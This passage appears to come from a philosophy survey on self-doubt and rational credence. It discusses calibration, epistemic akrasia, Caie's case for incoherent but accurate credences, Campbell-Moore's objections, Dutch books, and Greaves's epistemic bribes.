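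But someone who distrusts a credence that he is fairly sure he has can be incoherent. In another of Christensen's examples, a man planning a walk in London is 0.8 confident of sun and 0.9 confident that this is his credence. He suspects himself of optimism, so on the supposition that his credence is 0.8, he is only 0.6 confident of sun. Coherence then requires his credence in sun to be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and at most 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, but it is 0.8.

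Christensen concludes that a coherent agent must come close to self-respect to the extent that it is confident, and right, about what its credence is. He doesn't think this shows any special duty to oneself. If the man's wife has nearly the same credences about the weather as he does, and he is confident and right about hers, then by the same calculation he can't coherently think she is much too optimistic. In both cases, he must respect the evidence, including evidence that consists in someone's having a certain credence.

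### Recalibrating

Self-respect is plausible, according to Roush, in *Second Guessing*, only for an agent with no further information about how its credences relate to the truth. Her example is an eyewitness who is 0.95 confident that John is the murderer, and who then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Let z be the objective probability that p is true, given that the agent has credence n in it. Roush proposes that

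c(p | c(p) = n, and the objective probability of p given c(p) = n is z) = z.

The witness should lower her credence to 0.7 if people who are 0.95 confident in such circumstances are right 70 percent of the time, and raise it to 0.99 if they are right 99 percent of the time. This rule is based on Lewis's Principal Principle about objective chances. Under the rule, she treats her own confidence like a thermometer reading, and she should treat other people's confidence the same way.

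Roush argues that the witness, once at 0.7, does not have to recalibrate again unless she gets new evidence. She would need to know how often people are right when they start at 0.95 and then come down to 0.7 after reading some psychology, and she is unlikely to have such figures. This seems right for the witness but not for the neurologist, who knows how the machine responds to every credence. If the neurologist starts at 0.95, the rule sends her to 0, then to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever.

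Roush also thinks that her approach escapes Egan and Elga's limits. On her view, the witness can coherently be 0.95 confident that John did it, be almost certain that this is her credence, and believe that such confidence goes with a probability of only 0.7. The probability axioms alone allow this, because they don't connect credences to objective probabilities. But the combination is incoherent if she already has the conditional credence that Roush's rule requires. If she is 0.99 confident that both facts about herself hold, her credence in John's guilt can be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703.

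A coherent agent can learn that it is unreliable. Suppose an agent is certain that its credence in p is 0.8, and thinks the probability of p given that credence is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The average is 0.8, so the agent is coherent and transparent, and it follows Roush's rule. If it then learns that the probability is 0.7, it lowers its credence to 0.7.

This also helps answer an objection that Roush raises against Egan and Elga. Roush asks what reason the geology professor has to change her present opinions if she can only call her past self an anti-expert. A coherent professor had that reason before she learned that her record was bad, because her credences on the supposition that it was bad already differed from her actual ones. She can revise her opinions without ever being confident that her present credences are wrong.

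### Doubting that one's credences are rational

An agent may also doubt that its credences are rational, meaning that they are the ones its evidence supports. Carr discusses a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which Jane looks at a clock with no marks on its face. She can tell what it reads only to within one minute, so if it reads 4:21, her evidence leaves open 4:20, 4:21 and 4:22. Suppose it does read 4:21, and she has credence 1/3 in each. Her evidence supports these credences only if the clock reads 4:21. If it read 4:20, for example, her evidence would rule out 4:22 and leave open 4:19. She is therefore 2/3 confident that her credences are not the rational ones, although they are.

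How should one's credences relate to one's opinions about which credences are rational? A natural proposal is that on the supposition that r is the rational set of credences, one's credence in p should be r(p). But suppose that Jane's present credences are the rational ones. Then the time must be 4:21, so on that supposition she should be certain that it is 4:21. The proposal would have her stay at 1/3. Elga put forward a revised principle, which Roush gives as

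c(p | r is rational) = r(p | r is rational).

Jane satisfies this formula, because her credences also give 4:21 a value of 1 once we suppose that they are rational. So an agent can defer to rational credences and still doubt that its own are rational. However, Roush reports Lasonen-Aarnio's objection that the formula still requires the agent to treat some rules, such as conditionalisation, as beyond doubt.

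A weaker requirement is that one's credence should never be at the edge of the range that one thinks might be rational. Someone with a credence of 0.6 who thinks it might be too low should also think it might be too high. In *Be modest*, Dorst (2021) proves that if rationality requires this, and a rational person is certain that it does, she must also be certain that rational credences leave no doubt about which credences are rational.

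To see the main idea of the proof, suppose that 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are the only credences that might be rational. Dorst shows that under the requirement, a person who should be sure of this should also be sure that she should be sure of it. So if 0.5 is the rational credence, someone who has it should be sure that nothing lower is rational. If she thinks that 0.6 or 0.7 might be rational, her own credence is at the bottom of the range she considers possible.

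Jane is at an edge too. If the time is 4:20 or 4:21, the rational credence in its being 4:20 is 1/3, and if it is 4:22, the rational credence is 0. She can be certain that her credence of 1/3 is not too low, and she is 1/3 confident that it is too high. The average of the credences she thinks might be rational is 2/9, but by her own credences, moving there would raise her expected penalty from 18/81 to 19/81. She expects whichever credence is rational to do better than hers, with an average penalty of 15/81, but she doesn't know whether it is 1/3 or 0. Since nothing seems wrong with Jane, the better response to Dorst's theorem is to allow credences at the edge, and Dorst also leans toward this response.

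Jane's doubt is also a problem for accuracy-first epistemology, the view that every norm of rational credence follows from the pursuit of accuracy. Carr cites a result of Schoenfield's for cases like Jane's, where the possible bodies of evidence overlap. On the usual setup, the most accurate plan is to conditionalise on having received the evidence, and not just on the evidence itself. Jane receives her evidence only if the time is 4:21, so this plan would make her certain of the exact minute, though her eyesight isn't good enough to tell her that.

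To fix this, Carr separates the evidence that Jane updates on from the facts, in each possible world, about what evidence she gets. The best plan can then leave her with credence 1/3 in each reading. Carr offers this as a first step, and concedes that the accuracy-first view may be unable to accommodate doubts about which starting credences are rational.

### The pilot's sum

Evidence of impairment seems to create another conflict between accuracy and good sense. Roush describes a pilot who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, can impair judgment unnoticed. Suppose that hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only half the time. To calibrate, she would lower her confidence in her conclusion to 1/2.

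Conditionalisation appears to forbid this. At home the evening before, when her head was clear, she would have been 0.99 confident of having enough fuel, supposing her instruments gave these readings. Supposing also that she would be hypoxic the next day would have made no difference, because hypoxia doesn't affect how much fuel she has and she wasn't hypoxic at home. So if she conditionalises in the air, she stays at 0.99. Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalising maximises expected accuracy, so calibrating appears to make her less accurate.

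But in the air she also knows what time it is. The information that she would be hypoxic at ten the next morning had no bearing on her reasoning at home, but at ten it makes her current reasoning suspect. The relevant credence is therefore the one she would have had at home on the supposition that she had these readings and that it was already ten the next morning. On that supposition, she would have distrusted the sum. If her sums are right half the time, a credence of 0.99 in whatever they show has an average penalty of about 0.49, while a credence of 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25. So if conditionalisation takes account of the passage of time, it is compatible with calibrating, and accuracy favours calibrating too.

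This argument assumes that a hypoxic pilot should doubt what her evidence supports. A perfectly coherent agent has no doubts about arithmetic, so if the pilot did the sum correctly, calibrating may make her less coherent. Christensen (2026) mentions a similar worry in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, that someone who checks a proof correctly and then learns that her thinking was impaired may believe the premises of a valid argument while doubting its conclusion.

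It is also unclear what an impaired reasoner should be confident of. Roush discusses an example from Sliwa and Horowitz in which Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, which supports Anton's. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60 percent of the time. If each becomes 0.6 confident of their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Sliwa and Horowitz say both should be 0.6 confident of Anton's conclusion, but Ana has no way of knowing that she should be.

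### Believing against one's own assessment

If the pilot stays 0.99 confident while thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support this, she shows epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief or credence that one thinks is irrational. Horowitz argues that akrasia leads to absurd conclusions. As Roush tells it, the pilot would have to think that she had reached the truth by luck and, if hypoxia kept her confident, that she was lucky to have hypoxia. Jane's credence that it is 4:20 is a much milder case, since it is only somewhat higher than the average of the credences she thinks might be rational.

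Christensen argues in his 2026 paper that akrasia can be rational. He imagines Modini, a student who is 0.95 confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a disputed puzzle about rational choice. She learns that many decision theorists disagree and lowers her credence to 0.75. Older students she has reason to trust then persuade her that rational people rely on their own judgment and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She now thinks that her 0.75 is irrational, but she keeps it, because she cares more about being accurate than being rational and expects people who ignore their fallibility to end up with inaccurate beliefs.

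Modini's defence relies on immodesty, and Christensen thinks it won't work for everyone. Another student, Armod, is in the same position, except that the older students have also persuaded him to measure inaccuracy by the unsquared distance from the truth. He therefore expects an inaccuracy of 0.375 from his credence of 0.75, but only 0.275 from the 0.95 he gave up. Yet 0.75 is surely as rational for him as it is for Modini. Someone who used Armod's measure and knew that a coin landed heads 60 percent of the time would expect certainty of heads to be the most accurate credence, but that wouldn't be a reason to become certain.

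A defender of the accuracy approach can reply that, whatever Armod thinks about measuring inaccuracy, 0.75 still gives him the lowest expected Brier penalty (0.1875, compared with 0.2275 for 0.95). Christensen accepts that epistemologists may assess Armod this way. But Armod doesn't see his own credence as the more accurate one, so its low expected penalty can't be what makes it reasonable from his point of view.

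Christensen's own explanation is that evidence of irrationality matters only when it comes with some other reason to change one's mind. A hypoxic person should lose confidence in her sum because hypoxic people often get sums wrong, and she would have this reason even if she had no concept of rationality. Most evidence of irrationality comes with such a reason, so akrasia is usually a mistake. Armod has learned only that he didn't rely entirely on his own judgment, which has no bearing on Newcomb's problem.

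## Can incoherent credences be the most accurate ones?

The neurologist could not be coherent, transparent and certain that the machine would work on her all at once. Egan and Elga would have her give up the certainty. In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie argued that in such cases it can be rational to give up coherence instead. He argued partly from the conflict itself and partly from accuracy. The argument from accuracy is more surprising, because the pursuit of accuracy was supposed to justify probabilism.

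### A sentence that is true if one doubts it

Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) gives an everyday version of the kind of case Caie had in mind. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She can't hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

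Caie's own example is the self-referential sentence S, "my credence in S is below 1/2". S resembles the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true"), but it has a definite truth value once the agent has a definite credence in it. A credence of 0.3 makes S true, and a credence of 0.8 makes it false.

The argument needs Caie's premise that we should assess credences as decision theory assesses acts, by what happens if the agent adopts them. On this view, only worlds compatible with the agent holding the credences should count, whereas the dominance theorem counts all worlds. With S, each set of credences is compatible with just one world, so the agent should have the credences with the lowest penalty at the world compatible with them.

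Suppose the agent has credence x in S and y in not-S.

- If x is below 1/2, S is true and the Brier penalty is (1 − x)² + y².
- If x is 1/2 or more, S is false and the penalty is x² + (1 − y)².

A coherent agent has y = 1 − x, so its penalty is 2(1 − x)² in the first case, which is more than 0.50, and 2x² in the second, which is at least 0.50. The best coherent credences are therefore 0.5 and 0.5, with a penalty of 0.50.

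An incoherent agent can do better with credence 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S. S is then false, so the agent's credence in not-S is perfectly accurate and its total penalty is 0.25. Every other pair of credences has a higher penalty. When x is below 1/2, the term (1 − x)² alone exceeds 0.25. When x is 1/2 or more, x² is at least 0.25, and the total is exactly 0.25 only if x = 1/2 and y = 1.

This doesn't contradict the dominance theorem, for the same reason as in the mind-reader case. Credences of 0.25 in S and 0.75 in not-S are more accurate than Caie's pair whether S is true or false, but an agent that adopted them would make S true, and its penalty would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

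Campbell-Moore reports an unpublished result of Caie's that the same pair comes out best on any measure, not just the Brier penalty, that depends only on how far each credence is from its truth value and improves as that distance shrinks. The best pair does depend on what happens at a credence of exactly 1/2. In Frustrating Handstand, Carr's version of the case, that credence makes the proposition true instead of false. The best pair is then 0.5 and 0, again with a penalty of 0.25, so the best credences add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5.

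An agent with Caie's credences is certain of not-S, so its 0.5 credence in S doesn't reflect indecision. Joyce introduced credences as estimates of truth values, but the agent itself would judge 0.5 a poor estimate, since it already knows that S is false. It keeps its credence at 0.5 to minimize its inaccuracy, because a lower credence would make S true.

### What else the rule requires

Campbell-Moore's reply to Caie is to apply his rule to other sentences and see what it requires there. Consider S together with a longer sentence, "S, and it is either raining or not raining". The two are logically equivalent, and any competent reasoner can see that they are. But only the credence in S itself affects whether they are true. The best an agent can do is to have credence 0.5 in S, which makes both sentences false, and credence 0 in the longer one. This costs 0.25, whereas a credence of 0.5 in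 both would cost 0.50. Caie's rule therefore requires an agent to be undecided, numerically at least, about a sentence while being certain that an obviously equivalent sentence is false. Philosophers often take credences to attach to sets of possible worlds, and on that picture the two sentences are a single object of belief. (Campbell-Moore credits this example to Benja Fallenstein.)

Under the rule, the best credence can also be negative. Let N be the sentence "my credence in N is above −1/4 and below 1/2", and suppose for the moment that any number can be a credence. A credence in that range makes N true and has an inaccuracy above 0.25. A credence of 1/2 or more makes N false and has an inaccuracy of at least 0.25. But a credence of −1/4 makes N false and has an inaccuracy of only 0.0625, the lowest possible.

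Someone who accepts Caie's rule can stipulate that credences lie between 0 and 1, but must justify this restriction on grounds other than accuracy. The ordinary accuracy argument needs no such stipulation, because when the facts are fixed, a credence of 0 is closer than −1/4 to both possible truth values.

Transparency can fail too. Let U be the sentence "my credence in U is at most 1/2", and consider only the credence in U. If it is at most 1/2, U is true, and the penalty is lowest at 1/2, where it is 0.25. If it is above 1/2, U is false and the penalty is more than 0.25. The required credence is therefore 1/2. U is then true, but the agent is only 1/2 confident of this truth about its own credence.

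This result weakens Caie's case more than the other two do, because his other argument for incoherence was that coherent agents can't always be transparent. If the reason to give up coherence was to keep transparency, that reason doesn't support a rule that gives up both.

Carr, however, argues that rules like Caie's always require transparency, because being certain and right about one's own credences improves accuracy without reducing it elsewhere. Whether this holds for U depends on whether U and "my credence in U is at most 1/2" count as one belief or two. If they are two, the agent can keep a credence of 1/2 in U while being certain of the other sentence, and Carr is right. But the agent then has different credences in two sentences that it can see are equivalent. If they are one, the agent can't be certain of it without making it false, and Campbell-Moore is right. Under Caie's rule,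 then, the agent loses either its transparency or its consistent treatment of equivalent sentences, but not both.

These examples come from a general method. Suppose we want a sentence T for which the rule requires credence 0.8 in T and 0.4 in not-T. If T is true, the penalty for these credences is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. So let T be true if and only if the agent has exactly these credences or has credences whose penalty would be above 0.20 if T were true. There are three possibilities.

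- If the agent has credences 0.8 and 0.4, T is true and the penalty is 0.20.
- If its credences are further than this from the truth values 1 and 0, T is true and the penalty is above 0.20.
- If it has any other credences, they are close to 1 and 0 but T is false, so the penalty is above 0.9.

Campbell-Moore proves that the recipe works for any pair of credences close enough to one of the two worlds, as long as the language can describe the necessary conditions. For the Brier penalty, close enough means a penalty below 0.50 at that world, which includes about 79 percent of the square of possible pairs. So no weaker set of axioms could replace the probability axioms and cover everything the rule requires.

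A defender of Caie could answer that T is rigged. If a rich eccentric pays people to stand on one leg, a theory of what to do isn't bad for implying that they should. This is a reasonable answer about T, but it shows how far the rule has moved from the original project of finding constraints that hold for an agent's credences whatever they are about.

### Different scores, different credences

The ordinary dominance argument gives the same verdict for every continuous, strictly proper penalty that adds up over propositions. Caie's rule doesn't. Campbell-Moore describes a sentence V that is true if the agent's credence in V is at most 0.5, and also true if that credence is at most 0.6 and its credence in not-V is at least 0.2. Otherwise V is false. Two pairs of credences compete to be the best, and both make V true. This is how they fare under three penalties:

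| Penalty | 0.5 in V, 0 in not-V | 0.6 in V, 0.2 in not-V |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Absolute distance | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to what actually happened. The thesis treats the logarithmic and Brier penalties as giving the same result in this case, but the calculations shown here give different results. Both penalties are strictly proper, so requiring strict propriety doesn't settle which credences the agent should have. Campbell-Moore also proves that most pairs of penalties give different results for some sentence.

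Caie could say that one penalty is the right one, that each agent has its own, or that an agent need only do best by some acceptable penalty. He could even say that one penalty is right but nobody knows which, so agents may be unable to tell whether they are rational. Defenders of the usual accuracy argument face a similar choice, because the coherent credences that dominate an incoherent set differ from one penalty to another. But their choice of penalty affects only which coherent credences are better, and the incoherent ones are irrational whichever penalty they choose. With V, the choice of penalty affects which credences are irrational.

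### Judging from the credences one has

Under Caie's rule, the agent judges each candidate set of credences by how accurate it would be in the world that adopting it would bring about. Campbell-Moore proposes that the agent instead work out what the world is like given its current credences, and then ask which credences would be most accurate in that world.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/3 in S and 2/3 in not-S, and knows it. Its credence in S is below 1/2, so S is true. In that world, the agent's credences have a penalty of 0.89 and Caie's pair has a penalty of 1.25. Credence 1 in S and 0 in not-S has a penalty of zero, so it is the best pair by the replacement criterion.

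The more familiar way to judge credences is by their expected penalty, calculated from the agent's current credences. The agent above is coherent, so by this test it would be content with 1/3 and 2/3. Campbell-Moore rejects the test because it leaves out what the agent knows about itself. In the thesis's example, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails, but she is also certain that her credences in heads and in tails are both 1. Her credences are coherent, and no others have a lower expected penalty, though she is badly wrong about her own mind. Roush would reply that this may show only that Sophie is ignorant. But an agent that knows its credence in S knows whether S is true, and it would be odd for it to ignore this when judging that credence.

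Under the replacement criterion, an agent should always adopt the truth values at some world as its credences. Those are coherent, so the criterion never favours incoherent credences about S. But once the agent adopts credence 1 in S, S is false, and the agent should switch to 0. S is then true, and the agent should switch back to 1. The neurologist faced the same cycle when she tried to recalibrate. Campbell-Moore accepts that whatever single credence the agent has in S, the criterion favours a different one, and in the thesis looks for stability in credences that aren't single numbers, such as intervals.

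The criterion also does badly by Caie's standard. At either of the two stopping points, the agent has credence 1 in a falsehood and 0 in a truth, which gives a penalty of 2, the highest possible. Campbell-Moore can reply that the criterion is for assessing the state an agent is in, not for choosing which state to enter. Even so, it does little to support coherence in the case of S. If credences are irrational whenever others look better when judged by them, then all credences in S are irrational, including coherent ones. Many accuracy arguments use a more lenient test, on which credences are irrational only if the better alternative also looks best when judged by itself. By that test, no credences in S are irrational, and Caie's 0.5 and 1 are as acceptable as 0.5 and 0.5.

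### Betting on S

Bets on S cause similar trouble. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if S is true, at a price equal to its credence in S. If its credence is 0.6, S is false, so a bookie can sell the agent the bet for 60p, and the agent loses 60p. If its credence is 0.3, S is true, so the bookie can buy the bet for 30p, and the agent loses 70p when it pays out £1. The agent's smallest guaranteed loss is 50p, when its credence is exactly 1/2.

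Roush's reply to the bet against Charlotte doesn't help here. The price of Charlotte's bet depended on one credence and the outcome on another, but the agent's credence in S determines both the price and whether S is true. Once we hold the price fixed, the agent is certain to lose.

Campbell-Moore generalises the result to every sentence that would be false if the agent were certain of it and true if the agent were certain of its negation. The agent is safe from a loss on any single bet only if its credence in each sentence equals that sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), which is impossible for sentences of this kind. By contrast, an agent can safely be certain of "my credence in this sentence is at least 1/2", or of its negation.

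If every possible agent can be made to lose, a sure loss no longer distinguishes good credences from bad. Caie suggested that an agent in this position should minimise its possible loss, although he doesn't think Dutch book arguments have any force as arguments about rationality. It isn't obvious what minimising the loss involves, because no pair of credences does best on every bet. Here are the sure losses for the two pairs, supposing that the bookie always takes the profitable side:

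| Bet | 0.5 in S, 0.5 in not-S | 0.5 in S, 1 in not-S |
|---|---|---|
| £1 on S | 50p | 50p |
| £1 on not-S | 50p | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 50p |

Campbell-Moore's best version of the suggestion is to minimise the average loss on single £1 bets. This favours Caie's incoherent pair, which loses 25p on average, while the other pair loses 50p. Minimising the largest loss on a single bet would allow either pair. The average-loss version is Caie's accuracy rule with absolute distance as the penalty. It therefore conflicts with the Brier version over the sentence V, where the credences with the lower Brier penalty have the higher average loss, 30p rather than 25p.

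Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent shouldn't bet on S at its credences. An agent that knows its credence in S is 0.3 knows that S is true, so it should pay anything up to £1 for a £1 bet on S. If its credence is 0.6, it should pay nothing. These prices avoid a sure loss, because whether S is true depends on the agent's credences, not its prices. For sentences that are only partly about the agent's credences, Campbell-Moore tentatively proposes a mixed price. A £1 bet on "the coin landed heads or S is true" would be worth £1 if the agent's credence in S is below 1/2, and otherwise as much as a bet on heads.

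This advice prevents the loss, and there are independent reasons to think that credences and betting prices can differ. For example, the agent shouldn't bet at its credences if the bookie knows more than it does, or if the offer of a bet is evidence about the outcome. But those who, like Ramsey, take credences to be dispositions to act can't accept this advice. The original problem also arises again for prices if the agent considers the sentence "my fair price for a £1 bet on this sentence is below 50p".

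The advice also has the odd result that an agent with credence 0.3 in S will pay nearly £1 for a bet on S, because it knows S is true. It is hard to see what makes this agent only 0.3 confident of S. The same question arose for Caie's agent, which had credence 0.5 in something it was certain was false.

### What the reply costs Caie

None of this shows an error in Caie's arithmetic. If we measure the accuracy of credences only in situations where the agent has them, the most accurate credences are 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S, which are incoherent. The reply can only support rejecting that way of measuring accuracy or denying that rationality consists in being as accurate as possible.

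The first two of Campbell-Moore's examples make Caie's position look worse but don't add a new kind of objection. The probability axioms require equal credences in logically equivalent sentences and forbid credences below zero, so both examples are further cases of incoherence, which Caie had already accepted in principle. The failure of transparency is more serious because it undermines one of Caie's own reasons for giving up coherence. The dependence on the penalty is also more serious, because without a choice of penalty the rule doesn't determine what an agent should believe, and Caie needs an argument for that choice.

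Campbell-Moore's alternative also has drawbacks. It disregards the effects of adopting a credence for a reason taken from Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who hold that credences should fit the world and not make the world fit them. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, objects that if epistemic norms are good because following them is a way to acquire accuracy, they can hardly exclude foreseeable effects on one's accuracy. Carr also rejects Caie's rule, but concedes that self-refuting cases don't favour either side. In such cases the agent can have either incoherent credences or credences it can't keep once it notices them, and neither option is attractive.

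The reply therefore makes Caie's view harder to accept but does not refute it. Campbell-Moore claims only that the traditional criterion looks more tenable once we see what the modified one requires.

Caie later turned against the general view behind his rule, though for a different reason. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* (2018), he considers the view that agents should adopt the credences they judge would do most to achieve epistemic goods such as accuracy. He grants that this view sometimes requires incoherence, but is "less certain" than some of its critics that this refutes it. He thinks that, as in ethics, the surprising consequences of a simple, principled theory that gets most central cases right may be discoveries rather than counterexamples.

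Caie's new objection is that the theory gets too few of the central cases right. To compare sets of credences by their expected value, an agent must have opinions about what would result from adopting each one. Agents often lack the concepts to consider all the possible results. Some of the expected values are then undefined, unless the agent happens to be certain that the results it can't consider won't occur. Caie argues that in a large class of such cases, where some credences are intuitively rational and others aren't, the theory must treat every set of credences as permissible, every set as forbidden, or none as open to assessment.

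## Should credences be judged by the effects of holding them?

In arguing for incoherent credences, Caie treats adopting a credence like any other act and judges it by its effects. Sentences such as S are rare, but judging credences this way gives strange verdicts in less contrived cases too. Hilary Greaves described several such cases in her 2013 paper "Epistemic Decision Theory".

### The leap and the imps

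In Greaves's case Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence improves his chance of clearing it, which equals his credence x that he will. As in Carr's handstand case, his average penalty is x(1 − x), which is zero only if he is certain of success or certain of failure. If Bob cares only about accuracy, he should therefore make himself certain of one or the other, and it doesn't matter which. Yet a credence of 0.5 doesn't look like a mistake, since his chance is 0.5 if he has that credence. Greaves reported feeling drawn to both views.

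The other case is Imps. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. She has to form credences about all eleven children.

If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten has a chance of 1/2 of coming out. The best she can do is to have credence 1/2 in each, which costs 0.25 a child, or 2.5 in total. If she can instead become certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can then be certain, and right, about each of them, and her whole penalty is the 1 she pays for denying what she sees. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, derive her average penalty for every value of x:

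(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so complete denial is best.

Greaves called this an epistemic bribe. Whether Emily does better by taking it depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With three, she does better to believe her eyes, which gives an average penalty of 0.75. With four, every value of x gives an average penalty of exactly 1, and with five or more she does better to take the bribe. The result also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Under the logarithmic penalty, credence 0 in a truth has an infinite penalty, so Emily should never deny the child completely. But with ten children, a credence of 0.1 gives her an average penalty of about 4.3, compared with 6.9 for believing her eyes. Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that someone can construct a bribe that improves the agent's accuracy under any measure.

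Unlike Caie's agent, Emily can take the bribe without becoming incoherent. She seems irrational because she ignores conclusive evidence. Greaves thought that any theory based on accuracy would require her to ignore it, because when penalties are added up, a large gain on ten propositions can outweigh a loss on one.

### Three kinds of expected accuracy

Carr traces the trouble to an ambiguity in "expected accuracy", which could refer to three different quantities. Let c be the agent's current credences, d the credences she is considering, and U(d, w) the accuracy of d in world w, which we can measure by the negative of the Brier penalty.

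- Causal expected accuracy is the sum of c(k) × U(d, k). Each k is a dependency hypothesis, which specifies how the facts depend causally on the credences the agent adopts, and U(d, k) is how accurate d would be if she adopted it and k were true.
- Evidential expected accuracy is the sum of c(w | she adopts d) × U(d, w).
- Nonconsequentialist expected accuracy is the sum of c(w) × U(d, w).

Two of these come from ordinary decision theory, with accuracy as the only goal. But the accuracy arguments for coherence and conditionalisation use the nonconsequentialist quantity, which leaves out any difference adopting d would make.

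Suppose the yoga student is 0.5 confident that she will do the handstand and considers credences of 1, 0.5 and 0. Her teacher's information leaves only two dependency hypotheses. On both, she would succeed if she were certain of success and fail if she were certain of failure, so credences of 1 and 0 each have a penalty of 0. The hypotheses differ over whether she would succeed with a credence of 0.5, but that credence has a penalty of 0.25 either way. The evidential calculation gives the same penalties, because if she supposes that she will be certain of success, she can infer that she will succeed. The nonconsequentialist calculation uses her current credence of 0.5 throughout, so a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

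| Credence considered | Causal penalty | Evidential penalty | Nonconsequentialist penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The causal and evidential figures agree because the student's confidence causes her success. They would differ if strong arms made students both confident and able, so that a student's credence matched her chance of success but changing her credence would not strengthen her arms. Certainty would still have an evidential penalty of zero. But for a student who was 0.5 confident, its causal penalty would be 0.5, and she would do best, on the causal measure, to keep her credence at 0.5.

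Carr thinks the nonconsequentialist figure for certainty can't be an expected penalty. The student knows that if she becomes certain of success, her credence will be perfectly accurate, and the expected value of a known quantity is that quantity. The 0.5 in the table is at most the expected distance between the truth and the number 1, whether or not anyone has a credence of 1.

### Coherence or the aim of truth

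The dominance theorem relies on strict propriety. If we calculate expected accuracy causally, strict propriety fails for the student on any measure of accuracy under which only certainty can be perfectly accurate. Whenever her credence is strictly between 0 and 1, she expects that credences of 0 and 1 would each be more accurate.

If we calculate evidentially, Carr argues, propriety becomes trivial. Only a transparent agent can do best by this standard, and a transparent agent gives probability 0 to having any credences but its own. On the usual definition, it then has no conditional credences on the supposition that it adopts different ones. Its own credences win because nothing competes with them. (Some theories of conditional probability do allow suppositions with probability 0. If the student used one and went on trusting her teacher, propriety would fail here too.)

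The case for conditionalisation has the same weakness. Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition, conditional on evidence E, is q. The algebra used to show that the forecaster should stay at 0.6 also shows that the agent minimises her average penalty across the worlds where she learns E by planning to adopt credence q, as conditionalisation requires. But that algebra assumes q stays the same whatever credence she adopts. In the handstand case, the teacher's announcement is the evidence, and it says that the student's chance will equal her credence x. Her average penalty is therefore x(1 − x), which is highest at 0.5, so if her conditional credence was 0.5, conditionalising is the least accurate plan she could follow.

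Carr gives three reasons for thinking that a rational student might have had a conditional credence of 0.5, against the possible objection that none would. First, she might have good evidence, from past experience or a brain scan, that she tends to remain unsure in situations like this, and so that her chance of success will be middling. Second, the teacher's announcement treats success and failure symmetrically. Third, it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

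Carr concludes that defenders of the accuracy arguments face a dilemma. If they judge credences by their consequences, they can say that belief aims at truth, but they must sometimes give up coherence or conditionalisation. If they use the nonconsequentialist quantity, they keep both norms but lose their explanation of why anyone should follow them. The student who uses this quantity keeps her credence at 0.5, even though she knows she could have had a perfectly accurate one.

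Carr would keep the norms and give up the explanation. The handstand case supports this choice better than Caie's cases do, because in it the consequentialist rules forbid a credence that seems entirely reasonable.

If we give up the explanation and use the nonconsequentialist quantity, however, we have to accept someone who is certain that it is raining and also certain that she doesn't believe it is. Her credences can be coherent, and by this measure she expects no others to be more accurate. Yet Joyce had compared violators of strict propriety to this kind of person. We could forbid credences that are logically guaranteed to be less accurate than some alternative. But this rule would require transparency, and Carr thinks that psychology could give a rational person reason to doubt what her own credences are.

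### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein think the dilemma fails to distinguish judging the state of having a credence from judging the act of adopting it. In an example they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he wouldn't correct it by changing the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record.

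Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, whereas an act is good to the extent that it makes the world fit the agent's desires. On this view, a belief that makes itself true is no better or worse than any other true belief.

Konek and Levinstein derive two tests from this. Both tell the agent to prefer whatever has the highest estimated value, but acts and states have different kinds of value. For the act of adopting d, they add up

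c(w, supposing she were to adopt d) × U(d, w),

which is a form of causal expected accuracy. For the state d, they normally use the nonconsequentialist sum, with the agent's credences as they are. They thereby give Carr's uninterpreted quantity a meaning. It estimates how well a state fits the world, whatever would happen if someone entered that state.

They argue that only the test for states concerns epistemic rationality. Building the Large Hadron Collider made physicists' beliefs more accurate, and reading your sister's diary might do the same for yours, but failing to do these things isn't an epistemic fault. Adopting a credence for its effects is likewise a practical decision, even if the person making it cares only about accuracy.

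So if Emily wants only accuracy, she has good practical reason to take the bribe, but taking it will make her epistemically irrational. Once she has taken it, she knows that credence 1 for all eleven children would fit the world perfectly, while her own credences have a penalty of 1. She also knows that if she switched to credence 1 for all eleven, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would rise to 5. On Konek and Levinstein's view, this gives her a reason not to switch, but it does not justify her current credences.

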